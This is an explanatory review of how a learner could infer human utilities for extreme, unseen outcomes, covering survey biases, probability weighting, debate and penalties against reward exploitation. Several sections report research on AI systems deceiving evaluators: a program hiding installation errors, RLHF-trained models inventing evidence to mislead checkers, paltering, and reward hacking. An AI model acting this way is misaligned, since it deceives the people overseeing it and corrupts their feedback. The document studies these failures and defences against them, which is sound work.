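Nobody has lived through some of the outcomes that matter most, such as the destruction of a whole city. In the comments under Armstrong's 2015 post, Mennen doubted that a learner could find out how people value such outcomes. The space of possible outcomes is enormous, he wrote, and people may not understand the extreme ones well enough to be tested on them. Thirty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a billion outcomes, so a learner has to infer most utilities from a few. Mennen then set the objection aside, unsure whether it was central to the disagreement.

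### Do extreme outcomes need settling?

Armstrong had argued in the post that people only need to settle the choices they are likely to face, and that they could do this one situation at a time. A planner who ranks plans by their median outcome has to put outcomes in order, but she never has to decide how many times worse a disaster is than a bad day.

Rare outcomes can determine which choice has the highest expected utility. Suppose a town has a 0.1% chance each year of a flood that would destroy it. A barrier would prevent the flood but lower the residents' total utility by 1 point a year. Over 50 years the chance of a flood is 4.9%, so the median outcome is no flood, and a council that chooses by the median won't build the barrier however terrible the flood would be. A council that maximizes expected utility will build it if the flood is worse than −1,000 points, so it needs to know the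 utility of something no resident has experienced.

Commenters gave sharper versions of the objection. One described a plan with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or the universe turned into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. Another commenter pointed out that house insurance is worth nothing under this rule, because losing a house falls in the worse half of outcomes with or without a payout.

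Armstrong replied that the median does much better when people consider all their decisions together. Suppose the town faces a thousand independent disasters, each with a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one is then 63%, so the median outcome includes a disaster and the council starts taking precautions. But it can stop after preventing 308 of them, because the chance of at least one of the other 692 is just under 50%. Armstrong acknowledged a similar result in his own example about seat belts, though he expected the planner to do better once less serious injuries counted too.

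He also conceded that some rare choices may be extremely good or bad, and that people may know this from reasoning rather than experience. He tentatively suggested adding hypothetical choices to the list, so that the planner gives them more attention than their probability would justify. Mennen's doubt applies here too, because adding the flood to the list only helps if the residents can judge how bad it would be.

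### Outcomes missing from the data

Suppose the town has never had more than 100,000 visitors a year, and a learner has unlimited data on which numbers of visitors the residents prefer, up to that limit. Two utility functions fit the data equally well:

$$u_1(x)=\frac{x}{10},\qquad u_2(x)=\frac{x}{10}-\frac{\max(0,\,x-100)}{5}$$

where x is the number of visitors in thousands.

| Visitors a year | First utility function | Second utility function |
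|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 50 | −30 |

The functions agree on every outcome in the data, so no further answers about ordinary years can distinguish them. Most methods would choose the first because it is simpler. If the second actually describes the residents' preferences, a planner that uses the first and can attract half a million visitors will do so and make the residents miserable. The more a planner can change the world, the more likely it is to reach outcomes where the data don't determine the utility function.

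Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine an extreme form of this worry, the hypothesis that almost any goal specification leads to human extinction if something pursues it far enough. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but identify conditions that a formal model would have to meet to test particular arguments for it. Each condition makes the model much more complicated, so a formal test may be extremely difficult. The more modest worry about visitors doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because a utility function can be badly wrong outside the data without leading to extinction.

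### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A learner can ask people about outcomes that don't appear in ordinary data, but their answers may hardly reflect the size of those outcomes. In a survey published in 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

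If those answers are taken as utilities, each bird is worth 4 cents in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the last. A power curve through the first and last figures would put the value of saving two billion birds at about $106. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and name a sum that matches how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the answer.

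Other economists disputed that reading. Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who focused on the percentages would reasonably have thought the three programmes were similar. Richard Carson reviewed later surveys and found that in most of them people did offer more for larger benefits, particularly when researchers had explained the options well.

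Those reviews make it hard to argue that people always ignore size. But answers can still increase too slowly with size, and economists don't agree on how fast they should increase. People might value the first 2,000 birds more than the next 2,000, or be unable to afford a hundred times as much. So the learner can't correct the $88 by multiplying it by some factor, and a small error in the curve relating answers to the number of birds becomes large at two billion birds.

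### Very small chances

To avoid asking for a price, a learner can use the standard gamble, a method that follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. It finds the chance of an extreme outcome that the person considers exactly as good as something ordinary. Set the utility of no change at 0. If she is indifferent between a sure gain worth 1 and a 0.1% chance of X, with nothing otherwise, then by expected utility

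$$u(X)=\frac{1}{0.001}=1{,}000$$

This calculation assumes that she gives a 0.1% chance exactly 0.1% of the weight of a certainty. Amos Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that people instead weight a probability p by

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 0.1% chance has a weight of about 0.014, so X is worth 1/0.014, or about 69. The table shows how the choice of formula affects the estimate. For losses, the figure is how many times worse X is than the sure loss.

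| Chance of X that matches the sure outcome | Expected utility | Weighted, for gains | Weighted, for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 69 | 119 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 277 | 577 |

The formulas differ by a factor of about two at a 10% chance and, for gains, by a factor of 36 at 0.01%. The town's flood barrier is a standard gamble too, because residents accept a certain loss of 1 point to avoid a 0.1% chance of the flood. If a resident is indifferent about building the barrier, the flood is 1,000 times as bad as the yearly loss by one formula and 119 times as bad by the other.

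A learner can't safely apply the weighted formula either. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from the choices of 25 graduate students, using probabilities between 1% and 99%, so applying it to a 0.1% chance is another extrapolation. They had earlier observed that people sometimes ignore very small chances. Someone who treats 0.1% as zero won't give up anything for that chance of X, however good X is. The range of gambles on offer can also shift her answers, as it does with ordinary sums.

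A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested a related way to test whether a person's utility function is bounded. The tester picks a tiny probability p and two outcomes, A and B, where the person prefers B to A. The tester then looks for a terrible outcome C and a wonderful outcome D such that she prefers "D with probability p, otherwise A" to "C with probability p, otherwise B". Her utility function is unbounded if such a pair exists for every p, however small, and bounded otherwise.

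The logic is sound, but nobody could finish the test. Finding a pair for one value of p leaves smaller values to check, and failing to find one may only mean that the experimenter hasn't thought of it. The test also relies on people's answers about the probabilities they judge worst.

### Judging what people can't see

A person may also misjudge an outcome because she sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback given under this limitation. In its model, a person receives an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the expected utility under that belief.

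The main example is a program that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if she sees the error and −6 if the program hides it, and that not attempting the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the program hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try. An empty log is then worth −1.2 to her, so she will choose it over a visible error about 98% of the time. Training on her choices therefore rewards the program for hiding errors, although she would rather see them.

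Lang and colleagues proved that, in general, the training must cause at least one of two problems if it settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best. Write J for how good a way of behaving really is, on average, and J_obs for how good it looks to the person. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^{+}-E^{-}$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates results and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is worse must have a larger gap between appearance and reality. Either E⁺ is larger, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is smaller. The second problem, overjustification, occurs when the system wastes effort on showing that it did well, for instance by printing a long log that the user would rather not read. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that the same events always look the same to the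 person.

Knowing exactly what the person believes when she sees each log helps the learner, but it may not be enough to determine her values. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the program suppressed errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of those two cases under her belief. If she thinks they are equally likely, her feedback is equally consistent with a value of 5 for both cases and with −90 for the honest installation and 100 for the one with suppressed errors. A system that used the second pair would always suppress errors. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback was ambiguous in that simulation too.

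*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to people who can see everything but can't understand it, such as someone looking at a mathematical proof that is too hard to check. This is relevant to extreme outcomes because someone could read a complete description of a future society and still be wrong about what living there would be like.

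### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the worry with real evaluators. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to check the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted wrong answers, and how much their overall approval rose after the models were trained.

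| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward fitted to judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

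The answers barely became more accurate. After training, the story model invented evidence or chose it selectively, and the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The reward model scored answers about a story without access to the story. The language model received so little of the story that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text provided. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems. If a system can't find the right answer and its reward can't depend on it, the system can improve its score only by sounding better.

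Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas with the original model it had stayed near 50%. They also tested the newer model under the original setup's restrictions, hiding the stories from the reward model and cutting them short for the language model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The original result therefore depended on the missing text and on either the choice of model or smaller changes made along with it. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

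People accepted more wrong answers after training, but the experiment is weak evidence about what RLHF does in ordinary use. It is better evidence about cases where neither the system nor its reward has access to the facts that decide which answer is right, as may often be true of extreme outcomes.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about selling products, the same training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Satisfaction ratings were therefore a poor measure of whether the model was informing people.

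### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

Armstrong's suggestion of adding hypothetical choices resembles a method that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues published in 2020, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their learner builds a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to generate imaginary sequences of behaviour. A person then labels what happens as good, neutral or unsafe. The learner can search for behaviour that its current reward function scores either very highly or very badly, behaviour on which several fitted reward functions disagree, or behaviour unlike any labelled before.

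Searching for behaviour with a very high score is useful because it finds mistakes before anyone acts on them. In the town, a learner that had settled on the first utility function would generate a scenario with half a million visitors, ask the residents about it, and find from their answer that the function was wrong. Methods that choose questions only from past behaviour would never ask about this scenario.

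Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task and a car racing game, among others, and it learned better reward functions than earlier methods. But simulated users supplied the labels, using the true reward function, so the experiments show that a learner can find informative extreme cases, but not whether people can judge them. The model of the world may also be wrong where it has no data. If it predicts that half a million visitors will spread out evenly over the year, the residents will be judging a situation that would never occur.

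Recent evidence gives reason for caution about the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without having an opinion, or make one up from whatever cues the question provides. When they left out the people with the most inconsistent answers in two datasets used for RLHF, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

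If inconsistency were only noise, leaving those people out should have changed the averages much less. The result doesn't show that the remaining people were right, since they may differ from the others in values as well as consistency. A person can also be perfectly consistent about an outcome she has misunderstood. Still, developers expected people to be able to judge the prompts in these datasets, and there is little reason to expect better answers about outcomes that nobody has seen.

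### Breaking a judgment into parts

When a question is too hard to answer directly, a learner can divide it into easier ones. OpenAI researchers did this with book summaries in 2021. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and people judged each step without reading the whole book. The results were mixed, and readers who knew the books rated only about 5% of the best model's summaries as highly as a typical human-written one. People who judge one step at a time can also miss a theme that no single passage makes obvious.

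Lang and Forré describe when a similar approach could recover a utility function. They assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. People judge an outcome by the features they believe it has, which may differ from the features it actually has. If the learner knows those beliefs, each judgment gives an equation for the values of the features.

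For example, suppose an evaluator gives a score of 3 to a clip in which she believes a robot hand grasped a ball and damaged the table, and a score of 5 to a clip in which she believes the hand grasped the ball without any damage. The grasp is then worth 5 and the damage −2. But in the first clip, the hand may have been in front of the ball without touching it, as happened in an early experiment. A learner that knows about her mistake will still give the 5 points to grasping the ball, not to hovering in front of it.

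Lang and Forré proved that the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome if the judged cases span all the combinations of features that can occur, meaning that each combination is a weighted sum of judged cases. The feedback can therefore determine the value of an extreme outcome that nobody judged. This is the most direct answer to Mennen's point about the size of the space, since with thirty features a learner might need only thirty suitable judgments instead of a billion.

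Lang and Forré give a proof but no experiments, and their assumption that utility is a sum over features is doubtful for extreme outcomes. If the number of visitors is a feature, the sum gives half a million visitors a utility of 50, the same mistake as before. The learner can avoid this by adding overcrowding as a separate feature, but then at least one of the judged cases must include overcrowding. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's features exactly. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models. This requires a linear translation from those representations to the person's own concepts that fits her beliefs, and nobody has shown that one exists.

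Splitting a question into smaller ones can also change the utility the learner infers. Suppose someone weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula, and X is really worth 69 times as much to her as the sure gain. Asked about X directly, she accepts a 0.1% chance of it in place of the sure gain, which suggests a utility of 1,000. The learner could instead use two intermediate outcomes and ask three questions, each comparing a certain outcome with a chance of one about four times as good. She will be indifferent each time at a chance of about 17%, so each step appears to multiply the utility by 5.8, which gives X a utility of about 190.

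The estimate of 190 is much closer to 69 than 1,000 is, because the formula distorts moderate chances less than tiny ones. But the learner's estimate of the same person's utility for X still depends on which questions she was asked. The chain also requires intermediate outcomes that she can judge. Several floods of increasing severity might lie between an ordinary year and the destruction of the town, but it is less clear what lies between ordinary life and a completely unfamiliar future.

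### Assisted evaluation

A person who can't check an outcome herself may be able to judge it with help. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge can follow an argument she couldn't have produced.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Every question had a known answer, and a few quotations were often enough to prove it.

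A dishonest debater can sometimes split a false claim into so many parts that nobody can find the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this in theory. One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Decisions about rare disasters may depend on such changes. For example, if a flood would lose the town 1,000 points, the town should build its barrier when the chance of a flood is 0.15% but not when it is 0.05%.

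*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses hidden behaviour more directly. A second AI system reads the full record of what the first one did and writes a critique, which a separate verifier checks against the record. If the critic correctly exposes deception, it gains c points and the first system receives a penalty. The critic loses c points if it makes a false accusation or misses a deception, and scores 0 if it correctly reports that nothing is wrong.

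The scheme can work even if the verifier makes mistakes. A correct report scores at least c more than an incorrect one, so it still scores higher on average if the verifier's average score is always off by less than c/2. Li and colleagues proved that all the stable outcomes of this game are then honest if the penalty is larger than what the first system could gain by deceiving people and some honest way of behaving is also the best. In tests with small language models, the method reduced several kinds of deception, including when the critic was weaker than the system it checked.

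This would solve the problem for the installation program, because a critic that reads the full record can report the suppressed error. It would help less with extreme outcomes. A debater or critic can tell a resident how many houses a flood would destroy, which brings her choice closer to the standard of informed choice. But it can't look up how bad she should consider the loss, because no record contains the answer. If two debaters disagree about that, the winner may be the one who describes a single drowned child more vividly, and the resident would be repeating the mistake Kahneman saw in the survey about birds.

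### Caution where data are thin

A planner can avoid plans that depend on the utility of extreme outcomes instead of trying to learn that utility. One way is to keep several utility functions that fit the data and judge each plan by its lowest score. The two functions both give 10 for 100,000 visitors, but for half a million they give 50 and −30. A cautious planner uses −30 and stays at 100,000. A planner that used a weighted average, with a 60% chance that the first function is right, would score half a million visitors at 18 and go ahead.

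The method works only if the functions disagree where they are wrong. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues fitted several reward models to the same comparisons and used them together to train language models. This reduced the exploitation of errors in the reward but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models sometimes made the same mistakes. If every function the planner keeps is a straight line, more visitors will score higher on all of them.

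Another approach is to penalise a system for behaving differently from a trusted reference, such as its own behaviour before training. RLHF usually uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty, but this can be weak against rare extremes. Suppose the reference has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some outcome, and training raises that chance to 0.1%. The divergence is only about 0.013. If the fitted reward wrongly scores the outcome at 100,000, the change adds 100 points to the average reward, so the penalty does almost nothing to prevent it. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that when the errors in a reward include enough extreme values, training can reach an arbitrarily high score under this penalty with no real improvement.

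Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which adds up

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q}$$

over all outcomes, where q is an outcome's probability under the reference and p its probability under the trained system. In the same example this comes to about 1,000 instead of 0.013, because dividing by q makes it very costly to pursue outcomes that the reference almost never reaches. They proved that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward if the fitted reward is correlated with the true one under the reference behaviour. In simulations that included traffic control and insulin dosing, it prevented exploitation of the reward better than the usual penalty.

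That guarantee needs a reference whose results are acceptable. It also provides no way to tell a wonderful unfamiliar outcome from a terrible one, so the system must avoid both. Gölz and colleagues also found that keeping a system close to its original behaviour can make the errors of a fitted utility function more harmful if doing so rules out the option most people would have preferred.

Caution comes closest to Armstrong's position, since it limits decisions to outcomes that people have been able to judge. That is reasonable for visitors, because the town can decline to attract half a million of them. But the flood can happen whether or not the council acts. If the council does nothing, it has in effect decided that the flood isn't bad enough to justify the barrier.
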